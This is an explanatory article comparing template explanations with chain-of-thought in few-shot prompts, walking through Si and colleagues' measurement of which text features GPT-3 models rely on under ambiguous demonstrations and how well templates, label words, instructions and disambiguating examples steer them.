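# Template explanations in few-shot prompts: do they steer a language model as chain-of-thought does?

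## What is a template explanation, and how does it differ from a chain of thought?

A template explanation is a fixed sentence added to the solved examples in a prompt to give a language model the reason for their answers. Every example with the same answer has the same sentence. If the examples are reviews and the answer 1 stands for a favourable one, the sentence might be "The review has a positive sentiment. Therefore, the answer is 1." Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) used such sentences in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* to influence which property of a text OpenAI's GPT-3 models rely on when they sort texts into two classes. They took the format from chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples spell out their reasoning step by step. The two look alike on the page but may not work the same way.

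### Examples in a prompt

A language model predicts how a piece of text continues. To make one classify reviews, engineers used to fine-tune it, which means adjusting its weights (the internal numbers that training sets) on thousands of labelled examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, explored a method that takes less work and leaves the weights unchanged. The model reads a prompt containing an instruction, some solved examples or both, and completes the next case by prediction alone. This is called in-context learning, and the solved examples are called demonstrations. A "few-shot" prompt has several demonstrations (the paper typically used 10 to 100, as many as would fit), and a "zero-shot" prompt has none.

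Brown and colleagues meant slightly less by "learning" than the word suggests. They left open whether a model learns a new task from the demonstrations or only recognises one from its training. A later textbook, *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), describes the demonstrations more neutrally as a pattern that maps some inputs to their outputs.

Here is a small few-shot prompt, in the layout that Si and colleagues used:

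```
Input: I stayed in my seat until the last of the credits had rolled. Label: 1
Input: The soup arrived cold and the waiter never came back. Label: 0
Input: We have already booked a table for next week. Label:
```

The first two lines are demonstrations, each made of an input and a label. The last line is the test item, and the model's answer is whichever label it rates as the likelier continuation. In symbols,

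f(x) = argmax over y of p( v(y) | prompt ),

where x is the test input, p is the probability that the model assigns to a string, and v(y) is the string that stands for label y, here "1" or "0".

The two demonstrations fit two rules equally well. Most readers will guess that 1 means a favourable review, but the labels could also be 1 for films and 0 for restaurants. Under the second rule, the third review gets a 0 because it is about a restaurant, even though its writer was pleased. Sentiment and topic are both features of the input, meaning properties that could decide the label. An explanation can hint at which feature the prompt's writer had in mind, whereas the digits alone do not.

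### The same prompt in four forms

Any of the following could stand after the first review.

| Form | Text after the first review |
|---|---|
| Label only | 1 |
| Template explanation | The review has a positive sentiment. Therefore, the answer is 1. |
| Free-form explanation | Nobody sits through the credits of a film they disliked, so the answer is 1. |
| Chain of thought | The review is about the film as a whole. Staying to the end of the credits suggests that the writer was in no hurry for it to be over. That is a favourable opinion, so the sentiment is positive. The answer is 1. |

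In the template version, the second review gets a matching explanation that doesn't mention soup or waiters: "The review has a negative sentiment. Therefore, the answer is 0."

A free-form explanation is one that a person or a model composes for a particular input. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, a survey of datasets that contain explanations, define it as an explanation that isn't limited to the wording of the input. Such explanations are now common in few-shot prompts, and they need not come from people. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, built demonstrations as triples of input, explanation and label, with explanations from human annotators, the model under test or a separate model. The writer, whether human or model, worked from the correct label. If the model under test first answered wrongly, the researchers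 gave it the right answer to explain instead. So an explanation in a demonstration usually justifies a known answer, even when it comes before that answer in the prompt. For the test item, the model isn't given the correct answer.

A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that leads to the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a word problem in which Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. The demonstration works out that the cans hold 6 balls, then adds 5 and 6 before giving the answer, 11. Wei and colleagues applied the method to arithmetic, commonsense questions and symbol puzzles, but not to sentiment, where it is less obvious what the steps should be.

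The chain in the table follows a later scheme called three-hop reasoning, which *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews* (2026) attributes to Fei and colleagues. According to *Application of Multiple Chain-of-Thought in Contrastive Reasoning for Implicit Sentiment Analysis* (2025), the model identifies the aspect under discussion, infers the unstated opinion about it, and then chooses a polarity, such as positive or negative. The scheme is meant for reviews that imply their verdict, as the one about the credits does. When a review calls a film "superb", there is very little to infer.

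### Before the answer or after it

An explanation can come before or after the label. *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022) gives the same demonstration in both orders. The input is a sentence about a person in black who is bowling, and the task is to judge whether it follows that the person is a girl. In explain-then-predict, the demonstration continues "Because not every person is a girl, this answer is Neither." In predict-then-explain, it continues "Neither, because not every person is a girl." The model follows the order of the demonstrations when it responds to a test item.

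Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes each order as a pair of formulas. Let D stand for the demonstrations, x for the test input, z for the explanation that the model generates and y for its answer. Adapted to a few-shot prompt, the formulas become:

- explain-then-predict: z ~ p(z | D, x), then y ~ p(y | D, x, z)
- predict-then-explain: y ~ p(y | D, x), then z ~ p(z | D, x, y)

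The sign ~ means "is drawn from". In explain-then-predict, the answer depends partly on the generated explanation z. In predict-then-explain, the model writes the answer first, so z cannot affect it. Ye and Durrett point this out, and add that the explanations in the demonstrations still influence the answer. The demonstrations D contain explanations whichever order is used, and D appears in every formula.

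Ye and Durrett class chain-of-thought prompting as explain-then-predict, and the formulas support this, since Sun describes a chain of thought as a reasoning trace on which the answer depends. Sun distinguishes natural language explanations from chains of thought by their purpose. The explanations are mainly meant to make a prediction accessible to people, whereas researchers introduced chains of thought to get better answers. Si and colleagues use template explanations for a third purpose, to tell the model which task to do.

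The terminology predates few-shot prompting and is not fully settled. The names go back to *e-SNLI* (2018), in which Oana-Maria Camburu and colleagues trained one network to predict a label and then justify it, and others to write an explanation and choose the label from that. Some recent authors prefer "rationale-first" and "answer-first", as in *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026). *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models* (2025) reserves "chain of thought" for a justification before the answer and "explanation" for one after it. This usage is more troublesome, since it would make the template sentence in the table a chain of thought purely because of its position. Ye and Durrett's terms are safer because they specify the explanation's position without implying anything about its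 content.

Si and colleagues put the template explanation between the input text and the label in each demonstration. Their definition of the prompt and the captions to their lists of templates both show this order, although their phrase "after each demo example" sounds as though the explanation follows the label. The prompt ends after the test input, so a model that follows the pattern writes its own explanation before the label, which makes this explain-then-predict. For the review about the booked table, it writes "The review has a positive sentiment. Therefore, the answer is 1."

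According to *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025), a model trained only to predict text needs to see example explanations in its prompt before it can write coherent ones. A model further trained to follow instructions will give explanations when asked.

Si and colleagues define the slot between input and label as a "free-form explanation", but they fill it with fixed text. They note that hand-written explanations are hard to obtain, so they wrote one sentence for each value of each feature.

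### What separates a template from a chain

Since both can occupy the same slot, the differences have to lie in what fills it.

One difference is whether the text varies with the input. A template explanation depends on the review only through the value of a single feature, so for sentiment there are two possible sentences. Si and colleagues used sixteen demonstrations, eight for each label, with each sentence appearing eight times. Anyone who knew the scheme could write every explanation from the labels alone. The explanations add only the name of the feature, repeated sixteen times. By contrast, a chain of thought for the tennis ball problem takes its numbers and objects from that question, so it would be useless beside any other problem.

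Another difference is that the prompt's writer chooses the feature in a template, once for all the demonstrations and, if the model keeps to the pattern, for the test item as well. The writer can also change the feature easily. If the reviews and digits stay the same but the explanation becomes "The review is from IMDB movie reviews. Therefore, the answer is 1", the prompt describes sorting by source. Si and colleagues have similar pairs of sentences for length, final punctuation, words in capitals and other features.

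The writer of a free-form explanation or a chain of thought also chooses what to mention in the demonstrations, but this constrains the model less than a template does. The credits matter in one review and the booked table in another, so the model has to work out which detail plays the same role in a new review. If the prompt demonstrates no reasoning and the model writes its own, the model alone chooses which feature to use.

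The last difference is whether the text includes intermediate computation. In the tennis-ball example, the model needs the 6 before it can add it to the 5, so later steps use the results of earlier ones. Wei and colleagues suggest that this lets a model, in principle, use more computation on problems that need more steps. A template explanation is the same length for every input and gives its verdict without intermediate steps. The template for length, for example, states the result without counting any words: "The review is shorter than 40 words. Therefore, the answer is 1." A chain of thought for the same feature could count the words sentence by sentence and compare the total with 40. (The written steps may not correspond to what happens inside the network, and Wei and colleagues leave open whether the network is "reasoning".) Free-form explanations fall somewhere in between. "Not every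 person is a girl" gives a reason specific to its example, but no later step builds on it.

Replacing the template explanations in a prompt with chains of thought changes all three things at once. If the model then behaves differently, the comparison alone cannot show which change was responsible.

### Reasoning with blanks to fill in

The boundary between template explanations and chains of thought is gradual. People often write formulaic explanations even when they are free to write what they like. Camburu's thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), lists dozens of formulas found by manually scanning a dataset of human explanations, and uses the list to filter out uninformative ones. One formula consists of the premise, the word "implies" and the hypothesis. These formulas vary with the input only because the writer has copied the input into them. Wiegreffe and Marasović warn against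 treating every template-like explanation as bad, and recommend accepting a fixed structure where the task has one.

Some of the best-known chains of thought have just such a structure. One of the puzzles that Wei and colleagues set was to join the last letters of the words in a name. Their four demonstrations all follow this text, with only the blanks changing:

> The last letter of ___ is ___. The last letter of ___ is ___. Concatenating them is ___. The answer is ___.

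For "Elon Musk" the last letters are n and k, so the answer is nk. The prompt's writer has fixed the wording, the order of the steps and the relevant feature as completely as in any template explanation. Wei and colleagues say the model need only "repeat the same steps with the new symbols". The prompt still counts as chain of thought because of how the blanks are filled. The model can copy the names from the question, but it has to extract each letter from a word and assemble the final string from letters it has already written.

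Their commonsense demonstrations are looser. Many of the multiple-choice ones start with what the answer "must be" and continue with "Of the above choices, only", but what comes next depends on knowledge of the world, such as the fact that a blotter absorbs ink.

The coin-flip demonstrations come closest to the template explanations of Si and colleagues. A coin starts heads up, two people each flip it or leave it alone, and the question is whether it is still heads up. Each demonstration lists who flipped the coin and how many flips there were. Seven of the eight then label that number even or odd and draw the conclusion. In the eighth, nobody flips the coin, and the wording differs slightly. Without the names, those seven reduce to two texts, one for "yes" and one for "no", which fits the definition of a template explanation as a fixed text for each label. Only the count of flips still makes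 them chains of thought, because the model has to get it right before the rest of the text can lead to the right answer.

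## How can one tell which feature a model relies on?

One has to know which feature a model relies on without a template explanation to tell whether the explanation changed it. Ordinary test accuracy may not reveal that feature. If all the favourable reviews in a test set are about films and all the unfavourable ones are about restaurants, a model that sorts by topic scores as well as one that sorts by sentiment. Si and colleagues therefore tested their models only on texts where the two features give different answers.

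### Demonstrations that fit two rules

The method starts with two functions, h1 and h2, that each take a text x and return 0 or 1. For the reviews, h1 is sentiment (1 for favourable, 0 for unfavourable) and h2 is topic (1 for a film, 0 for a restaurant).

Every demonstration must satisfy y = h1(x) = h2(x), where y is its label. The reviews about the credits and the cold soup both meet this condition. Si and colleagues call such demonstrations underspecified.

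More demonstrations of the same sort would not settle the matter. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, work with a common theory of in-context learning, in which the model infers the task from the demonstrations by Bayesian reasoning. The evidence that N demonstrations give for a task t* over a rival task t is

Σ log [ p(yₙ | xₙ, t*) / p(yₙ | xₙ, t) ], summed over n = 1, …, N.

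When the two tasks predict the same labels equally well, each fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the sum stays at zero however large N becomes. Tong and colleagues give the example of a prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris, where the rule could be "capital" or "largest city". If the model still favours one rule, the preference must come from something other than the pairs, most obviously its training.

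The test items must satisfy h1(x) ≠ h2(x) to show which feature the model relies on. In Tong and colleagues' example, the United States would work, since its capital is Washington and its largest city is New York. For the reviews, the test items are favourable reviews of restaurants and unfavourable reviews of films, in equal numbers.

### Counting the answers

For any feature h, the h-accuracy is the share of test items on which the model's answer f(x) matches that feature:

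h-accuracy = (1 / |D_test|) × Σ 1[ f(x) = h(x) ]

The sum runs over the |D_test| items in the test set D_test, and the term 1[…] is 1 if the equation in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. "Accuracy" is a slightly misleading name because nothing in the demonstrations makes either feature the right one, so a high score reflects the model's preference for a feature rather than its skill.

Suppose that a model answers 200 test items as follows (the counts are invented).

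| Test items | Label by sentiment (h1) | Label by topic (h2) | Model answers 1 | Model answers 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 favourable restaurant reviews | 1 | 0 | 92 | 8 |
| 100 unfavourable film reviews | 0 | 1 | 14 | 86 |

The answers match sentiment 92 + 86 = 178 times, so the h1-accuracy is 89%. They match topic 8 + 14 = 22 times, so the h2-accuracy is 11%. There are only two possible answers and the features always disagree, so each answer matches exactly one feature and the two figures must add up to 100%.

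The test set includes unfavourable film reviews to detect a model that gives the same answer to everything. On the restaurant reviews alone, a model that always answered 1 would appear to follow sentiment perfectly. On the full test set, it would match sentiment 100 times out of 200, or 50%, which is about what random guessing would give.

More generally, let a be the share of 1s among the answers to the restaurant reviews and b the share of 1s among the answers to the film reviews. Then

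h1-accuracy = 1/2 + (a − b)/2,

which comes to 50% whenever a equals b. A constant answer (a = b = 1) and a coin toss (a = b = 0.5) are two ways of getting there. A model that followed some third feature, equally common in both groups, would get there too. So 50% means that neither feature won, but the reason could be indifference, a fixed answer or a rule that nobody thought of. Reporting a and b separately would at least show up the fixed answer.

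### What GPT-3 did without steering

Si and colleagues ran this test in January 2023 on two versions of GPT-3: davinci, which was trained only to predict text, and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had further trained to follow instructions. They left out smaller models mainly because they often did no better than chance on the harder tasks.

Each prompt contained 16 balanced demonstrations in random order, with bare digits as labels and no instruction or explanation. For each pair of features, the researchers drew three random sets of demonstrations and averaged the results over 1,200 test items, half with h1 = 1 and h2 = 0 and half with h1 = 0 and h2 = 1. They also used a calibration method from Zhao and colleagues (2021) to correct for a model's general bias towards one label. Calibration makes the model less likely to give every item the same label, but can't rule this out.

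They took the texts from existing datasets and made each dataset's own label the default feature, h1:

- **Sentiment analysis** used film reviews from IMDb and reviews of restaurants and services from Yelp.
- **Toxicity classification** used online comments from a dataset called CivilComments.
- **Natural language inference** used pairs of sentences from MultiNLI. The task is to decide whether the first sentence, the premise, entails the second, the hypothesis.
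- **Question answering** used BoolQ, in which the model reads a passage and answers a yes-or-no question about it.

The competing features were properties that the datasets already recorded or that a simple program could check. Earlier research had found models using many of them as shortcuts. The table gives the h1-accuracy for each pairing, so a figure below 50 means the model's answers matched the competing feature more often than h1.

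| Default feature (h1) | Competing feature (h2) | davinci (%) | text-davinci-002 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Final punctuation ("!" or ".") | 98.3 | 99.1 |
| | Length | 98.4 | 98.6 |
| | Contains "food" or "nice" | 95.5 | 97.8 |
| | Contains a word in capitals | 92.0 | 98.4 |
| | Source (IMDb or Yelp) | 56.1 | 92.4 |
| Toxicity | Gender or sexuality mentioned | 47.9 | 45.9 |
| | Race mentioned | 53.0 | 50.9 |
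| | Religion mentioned | 51.4 | 42.0 |
| | Length | 36.6 | 45.9 |
| | Contains a word in capitals | 32.4 | 48.8 |
| Entailment | Genre (government or fiction/telephone) | 11.5 | 65.9 |
| | Hypothesis shorter than premise | 47.7 | 72.7 |
| | Negation in hypothesis | 58.1 | 65.3 |
| | All hypothesis words in premise | 30.5 | 60.8 |
| Answer to question | Question word ("is/was" or "do/does/did") | 39.8 | 79.7 |
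| | All question words in passage | 41.1 | 71.3 |
| | Question contains "same as" | 34.0 | 68.0 |
| | Passage length | 37.8 | 74.6 |

Both models almost always went by sentiment rather than punctuation or length. The one real exception was the pairing used as the running example here, sentiment and the source of the review. On that pairing, davinci split almost evenly, 56% to 44%, while text-davinci-002 still went by sentiment in 92% of cases.

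Si and colleagues found no clear preference in toxicity classification. That is a fair description of the results for the groups mentioned in a comment, but it fits davinci less well on the last two toxicity rows, where about two in three answers followed length or capital letters. The researchers also caution against concluding from such results that a model is unbiased towards protected groups.

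The two models differed on the tasks with pairs of texts. On average, davinci followed the dataset's label in 32% of cases for entailment and 38% for question answering, compared with 66% and 73% for text-davinci-002. Si and colleagues describe davinci as tending towards shallow features, but genre greatly lowers its entailment average. The mean for the other three features is about 45%, and when the competing feature was negation, davinci leaned towards entailment. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction training may have shown text-davinci-002 similar tasks. That is plausible, but the two models also differed in their pretraining data, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

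A feature bias is a property of a pair of features, so none of these figures measures the strength of one feature by itself. Davinci's answers followed length less than 2% of the time when the other feature was sentiment, but 63% of the time when it was toxicity and 62% when it was the answer to a question. A model can favor a weak cue if the other feature is hard to detect.

Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, give another reason to consider length. They tested five open models, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, with 16 demonstrations in which one class had the longest texts available and the other the shortest, and sorted the test items into six groups by length. On two deliberately difficult datasets, one for inference and one for recognising paraphrases, accuracy on each class fell as the test items became less similar in length to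 that class's demonstrations. The effect generally appeared from about eight demonstrations, and a difference of roughly three words in average length could be enough to produce it. Unlike Si and colleagues, Schoch and Ji did not restrict the test to items on which two rules disagree, so their results show that length had an influence but not that the models relied on it over a competing feature.

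People have feature biases too. In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) gave the same prompts to human participants and several models, including the two that Si and colleagues later used. Each sentence had two features, such as whether its subject was human and whether its setting was indoors. Each prompt had two demonstrations, one for each class, and the instruction did not include the name of the relevant category. People and many of the models got about 50% right, no better than guessing. But when the category was negation, people scored 100%. Tamkin and colleagues think negation may be especially salient to people but not to models.

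### Ambiguous examples in newer models

Ambiguous demonstrations could in principle have stopped mattering as models improved after GPT-3. Tong and colleagues tested two newer models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters. In one task, the prompt paired countries with sports. The researchers prepared ten "identifying" pairs, in which the sport was distinctive of the country, and ten "ambiguous" pairs that several rules could explain. They drew two, four or eight demonstrations from one of these pools and used the same test list for both.

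With eight demonstrations, the smaller model gave the intended sport 56% of the time after identifying examples and 16% after ambiguous ones. The larger model did so 60% and 20% of the time, respectively. Adding ambiguous examples did not improve the larger model's accuracy, which was 27% with two or four examples and 20% with eight. Adding identifying examples raised it from 42% to 60%.

A second task, pairing companies with people such as their founders, gave a smaller gap. With eight demonstrations, the larger model scored 85% after identifying examples and 65% after ambiguous ones. Both scores were lower than with two demonstrations, so something besides ambiguity reduced accuracy. The gap widened with more demonstrations only in the sports task, although Tong and colleagues write that it generally does. In the company task it stayed at about 20 percentage points or a little under.

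These figures measure accuracy on the intended rule, not h-accuracy. The model might give a wrong answer because it followed a rival rule or because it didn't know the country's sport. The two pools also contained different pairs, which may have differed in ways other than ambiguity.

Tong and colleagues dealt with both problems in a smaller experiment. They trained transformers (the type of network behind language models) to tell apart addition, subtraction and multiplication modulo 17. The input (0, 0) gives 0 under all three operations, so it doesn't help identify the operation, while some other inputs give three different results and so identify it. The researchers could set the share of identifying examples exactly. When every example was identifying, the error in picking out the operation fell from 50% with one demonstration to 0.3% with 64. When only a quarter were, it fell from 66%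 to 5%. The networks are tiny and the task is artificial, but the examples differ only in how much they reveal about the operation.

### Preference, ability and what goes on inside

A low h-accuracy can also mean that the model cannot detect the feature. Si and colleagues suspect this happens with word overlap between two sentences, which they think is harder for models to recognise. A control prompt whose demonstrations fit only one rule can check for this.

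*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes such a control. The model saw lists of two numbers, each followed by the number to select. When the demonstrations were [2, 5] → 2 and [3, 4] → 4, which fit "pick the even number" but not "pick the first number", the model chose the even number in 94% of new lists. When [4, 3] → 4 replaced the second demonstration, so that both rules fit, it chose the even number in 0%. The first result shows that the model could follow the even-number rule, so inability does not explain the second.

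Si and colleagues' measure has other limits that a control prompt doesn't remove. It compares two features at a time, and the researchers chose them by hand. A model that only looked for words like "delicious" and "dull" would agree with sentiment on most reviews, so its h-accuracy would indicate a preference for sentiment. Si and colleagues suggest that future work might find candidate features automatically, for example by clustering the texts. They also used only features with two values. The formula works for more, but an answer could then match neither feature, so the two accuracies might not add up to 100%.

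The main limitation of h-accuracy is that it describes only the model's answers. Yang and colleagues also examined attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. The outputs of some heads, when translated into words, describe the task itself, such as "cities" when the task is to name a capital. The researchers then gave the model a prompt meant to pair products with their makers, but included the missile Hwasong-6 with the answer "North Korea", which could be either its maker or its country. Heads associated with "maker" became less active, and those associated with "country" became more active. For the Bluesmobile, a car from a film, the model answered "America" instead of "Dodge". Yang and colleagues call this evidence exploratory, but it suggests that the rival rule was active within the model and didn't just match its answers by coincidence.

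In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined prompts with two ambiguous examples for each unambiguous one. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The attention heads that build the model's representation of the task gave more attention to the unambiguous examples. This difference grew when the examples could draw on information from those before them. It largely disappeared when the researchers replaced the ambiguous examples' keys, the internal signals that attention uses to find relevant text, with keys from unambiguous examples. All 16 examples in the baseline prompts of Si and colleagues are ambiguous, so such heads have no clearer example to focus on.

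## How far do template explanations change the feature a model uses?

A template explanation can almost completely change which feature a model uses, or it can leave the model answering at chance level. Si and colleagues found both results in the second half of their study, using the same two GPT-3 models and feature pairs as before. They tried to steer the models towards one feature in each pair and measured how much the h-accuracy for that feature rose. They also tested three other ways of indicating the intended feature, so the results show whether a template does anything that an instruction or a better choice of examples would not.

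### Five versions of one prompt

All the prompts in the experiment follow one pattern:

s, t(x₁) e(x₁) v(y₁), …, t(x₁₆) e(x₁₆) v(y₁₆), t(x_test)

Here s is an instruction, t(x) is the input text, e(x) is an explanation and v(y) is the string that stands for the label. The researchers changed one thing at a time and never combined the changes. Suppose they want the model to sort reviews by source (IMDb or Yelp) when it would otherwise sort them by sentiment:

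- **Baseline.** The prompt has no instruction and no explanations, and the labels are "1" and "0".
- **Label words.** "Movie" and "other" replace the digits, after the short question "Source?"
- **Instruction.** A few sentences before the demonstrations describe the task and end with "Please answer with '1' for IMDB and '0' for Yelp."
- **Template explanation.** Each demonstration has one of two fixed sentences about the source between its text and its label.
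- **Settling examples.** Eight of the sixteen demonstrations make way for reviews on which the two features disagree, labelled by source. A favourable restaurant review with the label 0 would be one. Si and colleagues call this "disambiguation".

Only one of the four changes, settling examples, adds evidence through the input-label pairs themselves. The other three use words to indicate the feature and leave the reviews as ambiguous as before.

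The templates for other features have the same form. The template for final punctuation is "The review ends with an exclamation mark ('!'). Therefore, the answer is 1." The one for religion is "The comment mentions Muslim people. Therefore, the answer is 1." The one for word overlap begins "All words from the second sentence also appear in the first sentence" and ends with the same answer.

Each method had only one wording per feature, and some wordings were better than others. The label words for final punctuation were "period" and "other", which leaves out the exclamation mark. In the instruction for review length, the question is whether a review is longer than 40 words, but the model is supposed to answer 1 if it is shorter. Differences between methods on a single feature may therefore come partly from the wording.

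### The average gains

The researchers steered the models both towards the dataset's own label (h1) and towards the competing feature (h2). They left out sentiment as a target because the models already followed it, except for davinci when the competing feature was the source. The table shows the average baseline h-accuracy for the intended feature, then the change in percentage points with each method.

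| Model and direction | Baseline (%) | Template | Label words | Instruction | Settling examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002, towards h2 | 30.5 | +33.8 | +24.4 | +24.2 | +21.1 |
| davinci, towards h2 | 46.9 | +14.3 | +15.6 | −2.4 | +18.6 |
| text-davinci-002, towards h1 | 59.1 | +6.9 | +7.1 | +12.2 | +9.4 |
| davinci, towards h1 | 39.5 | +14.4 | +11.9 | +1.6 | +12.9 |

Templates produced the largest gain in the table, 33.8 points, when steering text-davinci-002 towards the competing features. On average, the share of its answers that matched those features rose from 30.5% to 64.3%. Templates also came first in steering davinci towards the dataset's labels, but only by a point and a half.

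The 6.9-point gain from templates for text-davinci-002 towards h1 is probably a mistake. In the detailed results, templates raised the model's h1-accuracy by 8.7 points for entailment, 14.7 for toxicity and 8.6 for question answering, so their average can't be 6.9. Averaging over the 16 individual pairs of features gives 11.3, which would put templates just behind instructions instead of last. The same calculation for the 22 pairs towards h2 gives label words a gain of 12.7 points with davinci instead of 15.6, which puts them slightly behind templates. Averaging over pairs reproduces the other 14 gains to within a point.

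Small differences in the table don't justify a ranking in any case. Each result is an average over only three random sets of demonstrations.

### Where templates worked

Results differ greatly between features, which the averages don't show. The next table gives some of the results for intended features that competed with a default feature. Each figure is the percentage of answers that matched the intended feature, and the default feature is in brackets.

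| Intended feature | Baseline | Template | Label words | Instruction | Settling examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **text-davinci-002** | | | | | |
| Religion (toxicity) | 58.0 | 94.3 | 92.3 | 90.6 | 78.2 |
| Length (toxicity) | 54.1 | 96.4 | 79.7 | 80.4 | 69.0 |
| Genre (entailment) | 34.1 | 83.9 | 96.6 | 75.8 | 75.7 |
| Question word (answer) | 20.3 | 60.6 | 99.9 | 16.5 | 31.1 |
| Source (sentiment) | 7.6 | 73.6 | 99.5 | 98.9 | 99.3 |
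| Length (sentiment) | 1.4 | 57.4 | 72.3 | 18.9 | 23.9 |
| Final punctuation (sentiment) | 0.9 | 49.5 | 3.4 | 14.6 | 2.0 |
| Word overlap (entailment) | 39.2 | 42.3 | 36.1 | 35.4 | 51.9 |
| **davinci** | | | | | |
| Question word (answer) | 60.2 | 98.3 | 88.5 | 56.9 | 68.9 |
| Word overlap (entailment) | 69.5 | 50.0 | 62.9 | 63.3 | 68.9 |

Templates worked best with toxic comments. When the competing feature was religion, race, length, or gender and sexuality, text-davinci-002's answers matched that feature between 88% and 96% of the time. The model had no strong initial preference on those pairs for the template to overcome.

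The result for genre and source is more impressive because the template reversed an existing preference. With a repeated sentence about where the review came from, text-davinci-002 went by the source in 73.6% of cases instead of 7.6%. But templates also fell furthest behind the other methods on this pair, where the others all reached about 99%.

The result for final punctuation is harder to interpret. The template raised the score from 0.9% to 49.5%, one of the largest gains in the experiment, and no other method got above 15%. However, a model that guessed or always gave the same answer could also score near 50%. The template stopped text-davinci-002 from using sentiment, but the score is not evidence that the model used punctuation instead. It may have done so with one set of demonstrations and not with another.

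Several other results ended up close to 50%, which affects how to interpret the average gain of 33.8 points. In the 18 rows of detailed results for text-davinci-002, the baseline answers never matched the competing feature as much as 60% of the time. Answers reached that level in eight rows with templates, eight with label words, seven with instructions and six with settling examples. By that count, templates have no advantage over label words. Much of their higher average comes from cases where the model stopped using its old feature without clearly adopting the new one.

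Templates were more dependable than label words or instructions. Only templates and settling examples raised text-davinci-002's score in all 18 rows, though only slightly in some. Label words lowered it in four rows and instructions in two. For instance, the instruction to go by the question word ("is" or "was" rather than "do", "does" or "did") lowered the score from 20.3% to 16.5%, while the template raised it to 60.6%.

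### Where they failed or backfired

With davinci, templates lowered the score in five of the 18 rows. The largest fall was for word overlap in the entailment task, from 69.5% to 50.0%. The score for word overlap in question answering fell from 58.9% to 50.1%, and the score for the phrase "same as" in a question fell from 66.0% to 51.7%. In these three cases, davinci had favoured the intended feature before the researchers added a sentence describing it. Afterwards, it showed little or no preference between that feature and the dataset's label.

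At least one of the failures may have a simpler cause. For words in capitals in online comments, the paper lists the same template for both labels, which states that the comment "contains an uppercase word with all uppercase letters" whether the answer is 1 or 0. If the researchers used the sentences as printed, eight of the sixteen explanations were false and the wording did not distinguish the two classes. The results are consistent with this. Text-davinci-002's score on that feature barely changed (51.2% to 52.0%), while its scores on the other toxicity pairs rose by more than 30 points. For capitals in reviews, where the two sentences differ, its score rose from 1.6% to 44.0%.

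Negation in the entailment task has a similar problem. The instruction is to answer 1 if the second sentence has no negation, but the template gives a 1 if it has one. They can't both match the labels in the demonstrations, so one of them must be misprinted or describe the examples wrongly. The comparison on this feature is therefore worth little, even though instructions raised text-davinci-002's score from 34.7% to 63.4% and templates only to 43.8%.

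A few of the printed percentages are also wrong, though not by enough to affect the argument. For final punctuation with an instruction, Si and colleagues print 85.4% and 15.6%, which add up to 101%. Their average for the sentiment task fits 14.6%, which the table above uses. For the words "food" and "nice" with label words, they print 87.6% and 22.4%, but the average implies that the second figure should be 12.4%. The averages for entailment with templates, 38.4% and 61.5%, add up to 99.9% only because of rounding.

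### Steering towards the dataset's own label

People who use a prompt like this usually want the dataset's label and worry that the model will take a shortcut. Here the gains were mostly smaller, partly because text-davinci-002 had less room to improve. The table shows the average h1-accuracy for each task.

| Model and task | Baseline | Template | Label words | Instruction | Settling examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
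| text-davinci-002, entailment | 66.1 | 74.8 | 73.0 | 81.0 | 77.5 |
| text-davinci-002, toxicity | 45.9 | 60.6 | 52.8 | 60.1 | 57.5 |
| text-davinci-002, question answering | 73.4 | 82.0 | 81.4 | 78.8 | 76.5 |
| davinci, entailment | 31.9 | 37.0 | 38.4 | 33.2 | 53.2 |
| davinci, toxicity | 45.8 | 58.6 | 50.9 | 45.6 | 51.1 |
| davinci, question answering | 38.2 | 66.8 | 68.8 | 43.4 | 54.1 |

The largest effect of templates in this direction was in question answering, where davinci rose from 38.2% to 66.8%. The template was "The answer to the question is yes. Therefore, the answer is 1." But davinci did slightly better when "yes" and "no" simply replaced the digits, so most of the benefit may have come from having those two words beside the questions rather than from the rest of the template.

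In the entailment task, when the competing feature was genre, template explanations citing entailment raised davinci's h1-accuracy only from 11.5% to 20.9%, so the model still mostly used genre. Examples that settled which feature to use raised it to 53.4%, which is still near chance. When the competing feature was negation, the entailment template lowered h1-accuracy from 58.1% to 45.4%. Davinci may simply have been poor at judging entailment, so these low scores don't show that it misunderstood the purpose of the templates.

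### Why instructions failed on the base model

Instructions had almost no effect on davinci's answers overall. On average, they raised agreement by 1.6 points for the dataset's label and lowered it by 2.4 points for the competing feature. When davinci was instructed to identify the source of a review, the share of its answers that matched the source fell from 43.9% to 22.4%. The template explanation for the same feature raised that share to 74.2%.

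For models without instruction tuning, Si and colleagues advise against using instructions to specify a feature and recommend explanations or examples that settle which feature to use. They didn't test why instructions fail, but a likely reason is that Davinci wasn't specifically trained to carry out requests. An instruction appears only once, and the sixteen demonstrations after it are consistent with both following and ignoring it. A template explanation appears in every demonstration, so even a model that only continues the pattern will write a sentence about the new review's source before giving the label.

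Text-davinci-002, which is instruction-tuned, gained 24.2 points from instructions towards the competing features and 12.2 points from instructions towards the dataset's labels. This fits the explanation that instruction tuning makes instructions useful, although the two models also differ in their pretraining data. Templates still beat instructions by almost ten points towards the competing features.

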